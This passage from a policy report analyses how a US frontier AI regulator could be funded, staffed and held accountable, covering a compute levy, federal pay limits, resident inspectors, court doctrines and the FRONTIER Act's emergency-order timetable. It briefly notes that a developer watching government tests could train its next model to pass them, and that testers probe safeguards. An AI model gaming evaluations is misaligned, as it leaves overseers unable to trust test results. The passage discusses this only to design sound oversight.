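Thomas proposes funding that body through a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Users of foreign and open-weight models would contribute too if they ran them on American infrastructure. The body would set its own budget, subject to its government supervisor's approval. Congress would set a minimum and maximum levy as percentages of spending on computing. A government agency could use much the same system.

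The rate could be very low. If customers spent $200 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $100 million. Keeping the rate between 0.03 and 0.1 percent would keep the budget between $60 million and $200 million. The upper bound would reassure companies that the regulator could not grow without limit. The lower bound would give the regulator a protection the CFPB never had, because a hostile supervisor could refuse to approve more than the minimum but could not lawfully approve less.

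Thomas argues that the levy would dilute any one developer's financial leverage. It would spread the cost, but only a few companies would pay it, and some of them have a direct interest in AI rules. Google rents out computing power and builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in other frontier developers. Congress would also have to charge companies for computing in their own data centres, or developers could avoid the levy by building more data centres.

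A percentage levy would also tie the regulator's income to the industry's growth. If officials ordered developers to delay several large training runs, spending on computing might fall, and the regulator's budget would fall with it. This would give officials an incentive not to order delays. Basing the levy on average spending over several years, or setting a minimum dollar amount, would weaken that incentive.

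Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, object to industry funding more generally. They compare it to credit ratings, where the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is weaker for a compulsory levy, because developers could not switch to a different federal regulator the way bond issuers can switch to a more generous rating agency.

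Compulsory payments can still make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees, as they may have done at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks. The banks had to pay its fees, and in the years before the financial crisis Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of its income. The bank could also have moved to another regulator by changing its charter. A 2011 Senate investigation found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but their superiors did little to make the bank fix them before it collapsed in 2008. The fees were probably not the only reason for this leniency, since the office's leaders also believed in light regulation. But if five AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would supply 20 percent of its income, more than Washington Mutual did.

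Nguyen and colleagues would split the funding by task. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". They would also tie each company's multiyear payments to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. The split would keep developers' money away from the decisions they have most reason to influence. But the obvious source of neutral money is an appropriation, so Congress would have to protect the standard-setters from the yearly budget decisions that have kept CAISI small.

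## How can the regulator hire and keep people who understand frontier models?

Funding lets a regulator advertise jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that good engineers will apply, learn the work and stay. Whether they do depends partly on the regulator's founding law, which affects how secure their jobs are and whether anyone acts on what they find.

### Why an engineer would bother to learn the job

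Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A legislature decides how much freedom to give an official. The official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert, and later whether to stay or take a better-paid job elsewhere. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy. The "slackers" care only about pay and effort. The legislature can't tell them apart and can't pay a bonus for expertise. The argument then has four steps:

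1. Slackers leave for the higher pay. The expertise is worth little elsewhere, so they never acquire it.
2. Zealots will give up the higher pay only in exchange for influence over policy.
3. Future influence is worth little to someone who may soon lose the job, so zealots study only if their jobs are fairly secure.
4. The legislature gains nothing by giving freedom to an official who knows no more than it does, so it gives freedom only to experts.

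In Gailmard and Patty's model, either the zealots (officials who care about policy) become experts, stay, and shift policy somewhat towards their own views, or nobody gains expertise and officials just apply the legislature's rules. Gailmard and Patty call the first outcome "politicized competence". The neutral expert that civil service reformers have long hoped for doesn't appear in the model, because a neutral official would have no reason to gain expertise.

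In a simplified example with invented numbers, an engineer values her future influence at a regulator at $500,000, could earn $300,000 more elsewhere over the same years, and would need $100,000 worth of effort to learn the job. Before counting that effort, staying as an expert is worth $200,000 more to her than leaving, so she will learn the job if her chance of keeping it is above 50 percent. If a rigid statute halves the value of her influence to $250,000, she will leave without learning the job, even if she is guaranteed to keep it. A fixed list of approved tests might therefore protect an AI regulator from a hostile president but drive away the people who could improve the tests.

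Surveys support parts of the model. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) found that federal executives were more likely to plan to leave when their agency's senior staff had little influence over policy. Mark Richardson found that executives who thought their agency was politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to build expertise.

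Someone who learns to break an AI model's safeguards in government can take that skill to a company job. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude that agencies need quite different pay and promotion rules when private employers also value their staff's expertise. An AI regulator may find it fairly easy to attract people who want to learn and then leave, but it will find it harder to keep those who remember what each developer promised last year or know which test results would hold up on appeal.

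The model also implies a political problem, because engineers who accept a small fraction of what an AI company would pay them probably have strong views about AI risk, and a president who thinks the risk is exaggerated may see them as opponents. Recruiting from cybersecurity and the intelligence agencies as well would give the staff a wider mix of views.

### Career managers and political appointees

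George W. Bush's budget office graded federal programmes from 0 to 100, using 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions that agencies and budget examiners answered together. Half the grade depended on results. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) matched the grades of 614 programmes with the backgrounds of the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them.

Programmes under career managers averaged 69.6 points, while those under Senate-confirmed appointees averaged 63.5. After Lewis controlled for the programmes' type, size and political origins, appointees' programmes still scored five to six points lower, a modest gap that is roughly the distance between the 5th and 10th percentiles.

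Experience seems to explain much of the difference between career managers and Senate-confirmed appointees. Seventy-one percent of the career managers had worked in their bureau before running it, compared with 25 percent of the appointees, and they had been in charge for about 38 months, compared with 20 for the appointees. Earlier work in the bureau was associated with a score four to six points higher, and each extra ten months in charge with about two more points. Advanced degrees and private management experience made no clear difference. A star researcher from an AI company might therefore be a poor choice for director, even if they would be excellent at testing models.

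Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. However, only 7 percent of programmes had such chiefs, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can end most fixed terms early. Programmes created under divided government, which returns in January, scored about four points lower. Lewis connects this result with Moe's theory.

The grades are imperfect evidence because the White House graded its own government, although any favouritism would probably have helped its appointees. The gap between appointees and career managers was no longer statistically clear when Lewis used the five broad ratings instead of the numerical scores. Presidents also didn't assign managers at random.

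In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis studied 1,016 programmes and found that appointees from the president's campaign or party did worse than other appointees. Politicians sometimes choose experts even when no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* gives the example of the Steamboat Inspection Service, which politicians expected an expert to run even while they filled the Post Office with loyalists. An AI law could encourage the same expectation by requiring the director to have technical experience.

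Elections also affect the career staff. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) used the records of 3.5 million employees of non-defence agencies between 1988 and 2011. About 7.7 percent of senior career executives left in an ordinary year, and 9.3 percent in a new president's first year. The expected departure rate over three years was about 20 percent in the most favourable conditions and 26 percent in agencies whose outlook clashed with the president's and whose work the president rarely mentioned.

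Lower-level staff were much more stable. Professionals just below the executive level were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because they hoped for the jobs opening up above them. Most AI testers would probably rank at about that level. But a small office can't absorb departures as a large department can, and CAISI lost two directors and its head of AI safety within a few months. The data also predate the 2026 rule that removed job protection from many career posts.

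### Can the government pay enough?

Most federal professionals earn no more than $197,200 a year, a limit shown in the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, uses broader pay bands, but its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) have the same ceiling. Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

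AI companies pay several times as much as regulators. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, 2026). OpenAI's British company gave its 110 employees an average of about £2.3 million in pay and shares in 2025, up from £1.1 million a year earlier, according to company accounts reported by the Guardian and summarised by a Chinese technology site (IT之家, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*, 2026). That average includes sales and government-affairs staff, and researchers earn the most.

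| Post | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary federal scale | $197,200 |
| Top of the federal scale for senior scientists | $228,000 |
| Legal maximum for exceptional scientists at the FDA | $400,000 |
| Average cost of an Anthropic employee | More than $1.2 million |
| Average pay and shares at OpenAI's British company | About $3 million |

Congress has exempted some regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale before. In 1989, after a wave of savings bank failures, it exempted bank regulators and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. It gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002, after about a third of the agency's staff left between 1998 and 2000. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay outstanding scientists as much as the president earns.

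Special hiring authority is useful only if an agency can put it into practice. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security write its own pay rules for cybersecurity specialists, but the department did not launch the new system until November 2021. An AI regulator with rules due in six months couldn't wait that long. The FRONTIER Act dropped the special hiring authority in the June draft, so it would not let the regulator begin setting up such a system.

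Higher federal pay would help most with people who would like to work for the government but can't afford the pay cut. It wouldn't let the government outbid AI companies, since even $400,000 is a third of Anthropic's average cost per employee. But the two testing offices have recruited respected researchers on government salaries, so a regulator only has to pay enough that people will accept earning less in exchange for interesting work and real influence.

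Short appointments can also bring in people who would never choose a government career. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hires its programme managers for a few years at a time. Universities and non-profit institutes can lend staff to federal agencies for two years, extendable to four. Secondments can fill an urgent gap, such as a shortage of biologists before an important test. But a person who will leave in two years has less reason to learn how the regulator works, and may be thinking about the next employer from the start. A regulator could use short-term staff for specialised testing and permanent staff for inspections and enforcement.

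Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and scholarships that students repay through government service. Scholarships would take years to produce experienced testers, so they could only supplement better pay.

### What the experts need to do their work

Even skilled testers can do little without access to models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A law could instead guarantee access to unreleased models, including those that developers use only internally, and to versions without the usual safeguards. Testers need the versions without safeguards to find out what a model can do if someone gets around them.

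Testers also need access to a model for long enough to finish evaluating it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. If CAISI missed deadlines because it was understaffed, the result would therefore be the same as having no requirement. Congress could prevent this by letting testers extend the deadline when they explain publicly what remains unfinished.

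A regulator's computing power affects its independence as well as its speed. If testers run a model on the developer's own servers, the company may be able to watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Running the model on government machines avoids that, but the government then has to protect its copy from foreign spies. A sealed section of the developer's data centre might be a reasonable compromise for most tests, though tests that use classified information would still need government machines.

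Security clearances narrow the pool of candidates further, because American clearances generally go only to citizens and many leading AI researchers are foreign. Khan also warns that the agencies lack workable arrangements for sharing classified data and secure computers with model testers. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small cleared group in the intelligence agencies help shape the tests without writing them. They would also separate public ratings from details that only the developer or cleared officials may see. Most testers could then work without a clearance.

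### Inspectors who work at the plant

Regulators can learn some things only by being on site. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls on Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, and Amodei has proposed something similar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the practice after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

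The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally has at least two of its own inspectors resident at each plant site. The owner must give them office space and free access to the plant, and may not warn workers that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and maintenance, and read the records of faults. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for more technical inspections, so the residents don't have to be experts in everything.

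An inspector who works beside the same people every day may start to see problems as they do. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site. It also restricts their investments in nuclear companies and sends managers to check that the inspectors remain objective. When an inspector moves, the NRC loses some knowledge of the plant, but the inspector takes general experience to the next one.

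Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while inspectors were working there.

A resident inspector at an AI company would need to see training logs, test results, internal uses of new models and reports of security failures. Placing two residents at each of five developers would take ten engineers, probably more than CAISI's 2026 funding would cover. A seven-year posting would be too long at a company whose products change every few months and whose staff might become the inspector's next colleagues. Three years seems more sensible, with overlapping terms so that one resident always knows the company.

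Rotating inspectors between developers would put trade secrets at risk, which is less of a problem at nuclear plants. An inspector who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know valuable OpenAI secrets. Congress could impose criminal penalties for disclosing them, but developers might still share less with an inspector they expected to move to a rival. Posting inspectors to the regulator's headquarters between companies would give their most sensitive knowledge time to go out of date.

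### Experts with a stake in the companies

Most people who have built frontier models have worked for the companies the regulator would oversee, and many own shares in them. OpenAI's British employees received about two-thirds of their 2025 pay in shares. US federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, unless they have an exemption or a waiver.

Barring everyone who judges models from owning shares in any frontier developer is safer than only keeping former employees away from their old company's models. A former OpenAI employee who still owned OpenAI shares could also profit from a harsh finding against Anthropic. Officials who sell investments to comply with ethics rules can often postpone the tax on their gains, which makes selling less costly. But employees of private companies often need the company's permission to sell, so Congress may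 have to require developers to allow such sales.

The rule on past employment should be lighter. Banning everyone who has worked at a frontier company would exclude much of the best talent, and the small study of SEC lawyers found no systematic leniency among recruits from private firms. A tester barred for one year from handling a former employer's models could still work on every other developer's. The rules on leaving the regulator should be stricter for officials who approve safety plans in private than for testers who publish their methods.

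Clear rules would also protect recruits such as Burns, who directed CAISI for four days. If the law stated exactly which past jobs and investments disqualified someone, a president would find it harder to justify a political dismissal on ethical grounds.

### Could AI do part of the work?

AI tools can write test programs, try thousands of ways to get around a model's safeguards, and compare a company's safety plan with its records. In June 2026, cybersecurity specialists were already using the AI models Fable and Mythos to defend computer systems. A small regulator could use such models for routine tests and leave its engineers to investigate surprising results.

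The Commerce Department's June order showed the danger of relying on one supplier, because anyone who had built their work around those two models lost them overnight. A regulator would need models from several developers, and some it could run on its own machines. A developer's model may also overlook the same faults in its successor that the developer's staff missed, and using models from other developers as well would reduce that risk.

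Developers benefit from the same tools. In its June proposal, OpenAI reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. If AI doubles what each tester can do but also doubles the number of models to test, the regulator will be no better off. It may even fall behind. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure how fast AI is improving itself, and people will have to work out a method before they can automate it.

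## Which procedures weaken a regulator, and which keep it accountable?

Even when a regulator's engineers agree that a model is dangerous, officials can act only through the procedures set by law. They may have to publish a draft, answer comments, hold a hearing or defend their evidence in court. These steps give outsiders a chance to catch mistakes, but opponents can also use them to delay action.

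### Procedure as political control

Lawyers usually defend procedural requirements as fair to the people they affect. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed a political explanation in 1987 and developed it in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). They argue that legislators can't watch an agency all the time and that it is hard to bring an agency back once it drifts from what they intended, so the coalition that passes the law has reason to use procedures to steer the agency in advance.

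An agency that must announce its plans, take comments and publish its reasons cannot surprise anyone. The delay gives affected groups time to complain and legislators time to step in before the new policy gains supporters of its own. McCubbins and colleagues point out that Congress and successive presidents ignored years of official studies that criticised slow rulemaking and advised streamlining it.

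Procedures can also favour particular groups, which McCubbins and colleagues call "stacking the deck". The burden of proof is the simplest example. A drug company had to prove its product safe before selling it, whereas officials had to prove a chemical dangerous before keeping it off the market. Strict standards of evidence also help groups that can afford to produce it, such as trade associations when the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to let outsiders draft its standards. If a court expected an AI office with six engineers to prove every risk in detail, the office would depend heavily on developers' data.

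If the favoured groups later change their minds, the agency's decisions should change too, without a new law. McCubbins and colleagues call this autopilot.

The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. This is only one case, but it suggests that a comment period may mainly help whoever has the most to lose. In AI, regardless of what Congress intended, that would usually be the developers.

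### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators also need to find out what an agency is doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of doing this. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble themselves, through hearings, audits and regular reports. With a "fire alarm", they wait for companies, campaigners or constituents to complain. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, explains that politicians prefer alarms because they take little time, a complaint shows that some voters care, and a legislator can take credit for fixing the problem. Notice and comment makes alarms work better, because outsiders learn of a plan while they can still change it.

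Patrols may be more common than this account implies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concluded that oversight significantly affects what agencies do.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, works better for children's products than for frontier models. A parent can see that a crib is broken, but few outsiders can see a model that a developer uses only internally, and the public might not learn of a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report their own serious incidents within 72 hours. Members of the public could also send reports, but the Under Secretary for AI Security would not have to review them. Engineers inside the company are the most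 likely to notice a problem, but the bill does not protect employees who speak up.

The bill provides for some routine oversight. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. Congress would get a copy of each emergency order within three days and a yearly audit of the market for private assessors. However, the first report to Congress on safety incidents would not be due until January 2028, and it would contain only anonymized totals.

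### How long rules take

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, is the standard example of slow rulemaking. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months, or almost eight years. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

| Period | Standards issued | Average months, start to finish | Average months, proposal to final rule |
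|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| All, including one from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

More than half of the average time OSHA took to issue a standard passed before it published a proposal. Experts and officials blamed the delays on added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. But the basic procedure cannot fully explain the delays, because OSHA took about 50 percent longer than the EPA, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. GAO's witness told a Senate hearing that in some cases her office could not tell why a standard had taken so long.

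Delays in issuing a safety rule can lead to preventable deaths. In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health and labour, that OSHA had still not adopted a limit on silica dust that government scientists had recommended in 1974. OSHA estimated that the limit would prevent 60 deaths a year. It issued the rule in 2016. *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reported that a newer proposal, on dangerous heat at work, was still unfinished this October.

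Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Nine of the 58 standards had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and these took 55 months on average. The comparison probably overstates the effect of deadlines, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

A court can also strike down a rule that took years to write. In 1989, about ten years after starting work on the rule, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. The law required it to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the EPA had not properly examined less burdensome options. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the only type of asbestos still in use in the United States.

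Such cases may not be typical. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found little sign in 2010 that procedures seriously slowed federal rules in general, and they reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about Interior Department rules. The law professor Richard Pierce replied that most of those rules were minor, and that nobody had claimed minor rules were slow. Both sides could be right, because agencies seem to issue routine rules quite quickly but struggle with costly ones that rich opponents will fight in court. The main rules for frontier AI would probably be among the costly ones.

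### What the courts now require

After *Loper Bright*, much depends on which terms Congress expressly lets the regulator define. The FRONTIER Act lets the regulator define only some terms. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court should accept any reasonable choice. But the bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" and does not ask anyone to define "impending". If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model because three more months of training might let it help build a biological weapon, a judge would decide whether a danger three months away was impending. The Secretary would have more latitude on factual questions, such as whether tests showed that ability.

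The end of deference also affects regulators that want to do too little. Gersen notes that the EPA once denied having authority over greenhouse gases, and that the FDA denied for years that it could regulate tobacco. If an AI regulator read its statute narrowly to spare a favoured developer, a court would no longer have to defer to that reading. But someone would have to be able to sue, and courts rarely force an agency to bring a particular enforcement case.

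The requirement of clear authorisation in *West Virginia v. EPA* is known as the major questions doctrine. In January 2022 the Supreme Court relied on this idea to block an emergency OSHA rule that required vaccination or testing at large employers, covering about 84 million workers. The rule was only OSHA's second use of its emergency power since 1983. The FRONTIER Act explicitly lets the Secretary suspend a model's development, so a suspension order should pass this test. An order to stop a training run under a general consumer protection law could easily fail it.

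Another ruling limits agencies' power to impose fines themselves. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial in federal court. The Court did not specify which other agencies' fines require a jury. The FRONTIER Act avoids the question by requiring the U.S. Attorney General, or in some cases a state attorney general, to sue for every penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day for most serious breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order. This would slow enforcement, because a trial may take a year or more and the regulator's own officials could not bring the case. The Secretary could still suspend a model without waiting for a jury, since a suspension is not a fine.

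### Deadlines and thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what a developer's safety plan must contain, how to license private assessors, and which changes to a model or plan trigger new duties. All of these rules would go through notice and comment. OSHA took 39 months on average just to get from a proposal to a final rule.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and some of the work is already done. Khan notes that developers' published plans, California's law and the EU's code of practice can all serve as templates for disclosure rules. But the licensing rules would probably take much longer, because assessors and agreed test methods for the worst risks are mostly missing. An agency may skip the comment period for "good cause",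 but courts read that exception narrowly.

If the Under Secretary is late in writing the rules, safety plans would still go ahead, but outside assessments could stall. The bill lists what a safety plan must cover, and large developers must publish one within a year whether or not the rules are ready. Outside assessments, however, start a year after the first assessor gets a licence, so an Under Secretary who never finished the licensing rules could postpone the assessments indefinitely. Campaigners could sue over the missed deadline, but judges often respond by setting a new one. Congress could prevent this delay by setting a start date for assessments and letting developers use any qualified, independent assessor until licensed ones are available.

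The bill also makes the Under Secretary review the safety-plan rules every year. EPA officials told GAO that a similar duty in the Clean Air Act had helped them keep air standards up to date. OSHA has no such duty, and most of the standards it adopted in its first two years have never changed.

The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. Yet under the bill, the thresholds should also cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the computation threshold. If a developer built a dangerous model with half of 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to it, and the Secretary could not stop it with an emergency order.

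The restriction has the sensible purpose of assuring small companies that officials will not gradually extend the law to them. David Sacks expressed a similar fear about Anthropic's draft. Congress could offer much of the same assurance by letting the Under Secretary bring an individual model under the law on published evidence, as the EU does, and having each decision expire after a year unless officials renew it.

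### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose an assessor concludes on day 1 that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The table shows the slowest timetable the bill allows after the Secretary acts.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor determines that the risk is imminent |
| 4 | The assessor's 72 hours run out. It tells the Commerce Secretary, who serves a provisional order that day |
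| 7 | Congress must have a copy of the order |
| 14 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing, which it does |
| 44 | Last day for the Secretary to rule. The Secretary upholds the order and makes it final |
| 49 | The provisional order would have lapsed |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
| 224 | A first renewal lapses, unless the Secretary renews again |

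The Secretary can act quickly, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and advance notice can be skipped if the danger is too imminent for it. The developer then gets protections that Anthropic did not have when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June. In the order, the Secretary must describe the danger and what would end it. At the hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, and the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on. A final order needs a written finding, and the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must show each time that the danger still exists.

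Under the same timetable, the restrictions on the dangerous model could lapse by accident. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot make the order final before ruling on it. Suppose the ruling is due on day 44 and the provisional order lapses on day 49. A ruling on day 50 would be too late, because a final order can only replace a provisional order that is still in force. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts. Nor could any other federal official restrict the model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill makes these orders the only way to do so. A Secretary who wanted to help the developer could delay the ruling until the provisional order lapsed.

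The timetable also leaves room for an arbitrary order. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A Secretary with weak evidence could keep a company's model offline for up to 45 days, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. The June restrictions, by comparison, lasted 18 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would decide it. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public, unlike Congress, might never see the reasons for them.

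Another clause could discourage the Secretary from publishing methods for judging such risks. It requires the final finding to include a technical assessment that applies those methods, but only if the Secretary has published them. Congress could remove this disincentive by requiring the Secretary to publish the methods within a year and to include an assessment for every final order.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

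Emergency orders deal with models already in development or use. For reviews before release, the law has to specify what happens if the testers don't finish. OpenAI's June proposal would let the developer release the model anyway. Khan contrasts it with Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

American chemicals law has used both defaults. Under the 1976 law, a company that wanted to make a new chemical notified the EPA and could usually start after 90 days if the agency did nothing, so chemicals that nobody had properly checked went into production. Since 2016 the EPA has had to decide on each chemical first, so companies must wait for an understaffed office. In 2023 Congress's auditors reported that the agency had met the 90-day deadline for fewer than one in ten chemicals. Officials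 may also rush to meet deadlines, as the FDA's drug reviews suggest.

Whether a developer should be allowed to release a model when testing misses its deadline depends on what the testers have already found, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 200 such models is dangerous and would cause $20 billion of harm, which another month of testing would prevent, and that delaying a safe model by a month costs $150 million. Releasing these models then costs $100 million each on average (0.005 × $20 billion), and holding them costs about $149 million (0.995 × $150 million), so release is the better default. If early tests have found a warning sign that raises the chance of danger to one in 20, release costs $1 billion on average and waiting about $143 million, so waiting is better. A law could let a developer proceed when the deadline passes without a warning sign, and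 make it wait for a fixed extra period when the testers have published one.

The right default also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Waiting is therefore a safer default for downloadable models, even though a slow regulator would hurt their developers more.

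### A quicker outside check

Aviation has a faster way to review emergency orders. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review that finding, and the board must answer within five days. The full appeal must end within 60 days. The suspension stays in force during the short review, so a pilot the agency considers dangerous cannot fly in the meantime.

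Congress could copy this in the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would keep the power to stop a model immediately, but a court would check the preliminary evidence within days instead of waiting for a final order. If the Secretary's hearing ran late, the judge could extend the provisional order for two weeks at a time, so that a missed deadline alone would not lift it. Judges are not experts on viruses or computer security, and five days is little time to test a disputed claim. They would need security clearances and technical advisers, and they would probably side with the government in most close cases. But they could still recognize an order that had no real evidence behind it. On the aviation timetable, a developer the Secretary wrongly shut down on day 4 could be back online by day 11.

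## Should the regulator also promote AI or serve national security?

Officials may not issue an order if they have another job that matters more to them. Congress could give an AI regulator such a job by telling it to help American companies grow, or by placing it in a department that already does. Quick court review does little about this problem, though it can catch orders that officials should never have issued.

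### How a second mission takes over

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with two tasks, only one of which is easy to measure. If pay depends on measured results, the employee neglects the other task. For a regulator with both jobs, promoting AI is easier to measure than safety, because it produces new data centres and export contracts that an official can point to within a year. Safety work at its best prevents accidents, which is hard to demonstrate to a congressional committee. Officials will also notice if legislators and presidents care more about growth than safety.

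Officials also have their own preferences. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that the FBI resisted taking on drug investigations, and that the Navy and Air Force neglected transporting troops and equipment. These tasks would have brought bigger budgets, but they did not fit what the staff thought their agency was for.

*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) models when a legislature should give two tasks to one agency. In the model, each task succeeds or fails, and legislators see the result but not the agency's effort. They can limit the budget beforehand and reward success afterwards, for example with lighter oversight.

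Combining the tasks can help when the agency wants to do less of both than legislators would like. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that succeeding at one task with probability φ costs an agency φ² million dollars' worth of effort. If the reward for success is *b* million dollars, the agency maximises *b*φ − φ² and chooses φ = *b*/2. Certain success therefore requires a reward of $2 million per task, or $4 million for two separate agencies. A single agency that is paid only if both tasks succeed will ensure that both do for slightly over $2 million in total, because success on one earns it nothing without the other.

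Giving each task its own agency is better when a single agency would care more about one task than legislators do. A single office with $100 million for testing and promotion might spend $80 million on promotion, but separate agencies can't spend each other's money. Budget instructions are a weaker safeguard. In the 1990s California's legislature tried, with limited success, to make the state's transport department account for its spending so that legislators could see whether it had followed their wishes.

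Ting's argument supports separating AI promotion from AI safety, at least if the staff of a promotional department believe in their work. But his model deliberately leaves out any practical benefit from having the same people do both. That benefit can be large when doing one task makes people better at the other. For instance, engineers who test models learn what a testing standard should require.

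### Do regulators with several missions do worse?

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, compared 144 federal agencies using the Bush-era programme grades that Lewis had used to compare career managers with political appointees. For each agency, he averaged only the part of the grades that measured results, giving better-funded programmes more weight. He classed an agency as mixed if it ran both regulatory and non-regulatory programmes.

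| Type of agency | Number | Average results score (0–100) | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

After Carrigan controlled for funding and political leanings, mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, a fifth of their average score. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

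The mixed agencies did about equally badly on both kinds of work, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. If a second mission simply displaced regulation, the regulatory score should have been clearly lower than the other. Carrigan attributes the poor results to staff with several goals being less sure what their agency wants. The survey answers in the table fit this explanation, although the differences are small.

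The scores measure how well agencies met their own goals, so a regulator with unambitious goals could score well. The study included only 11 pure regulators. The White House also gave noticeably higher marks to agencies with a conservative reputation, and Congress may give mixed missions to agencies whose work is already harder. The study is still much better evidence than a list of famous disasters, because it includes mixed agencies that never had a disaster.

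### The Minerals Management Service

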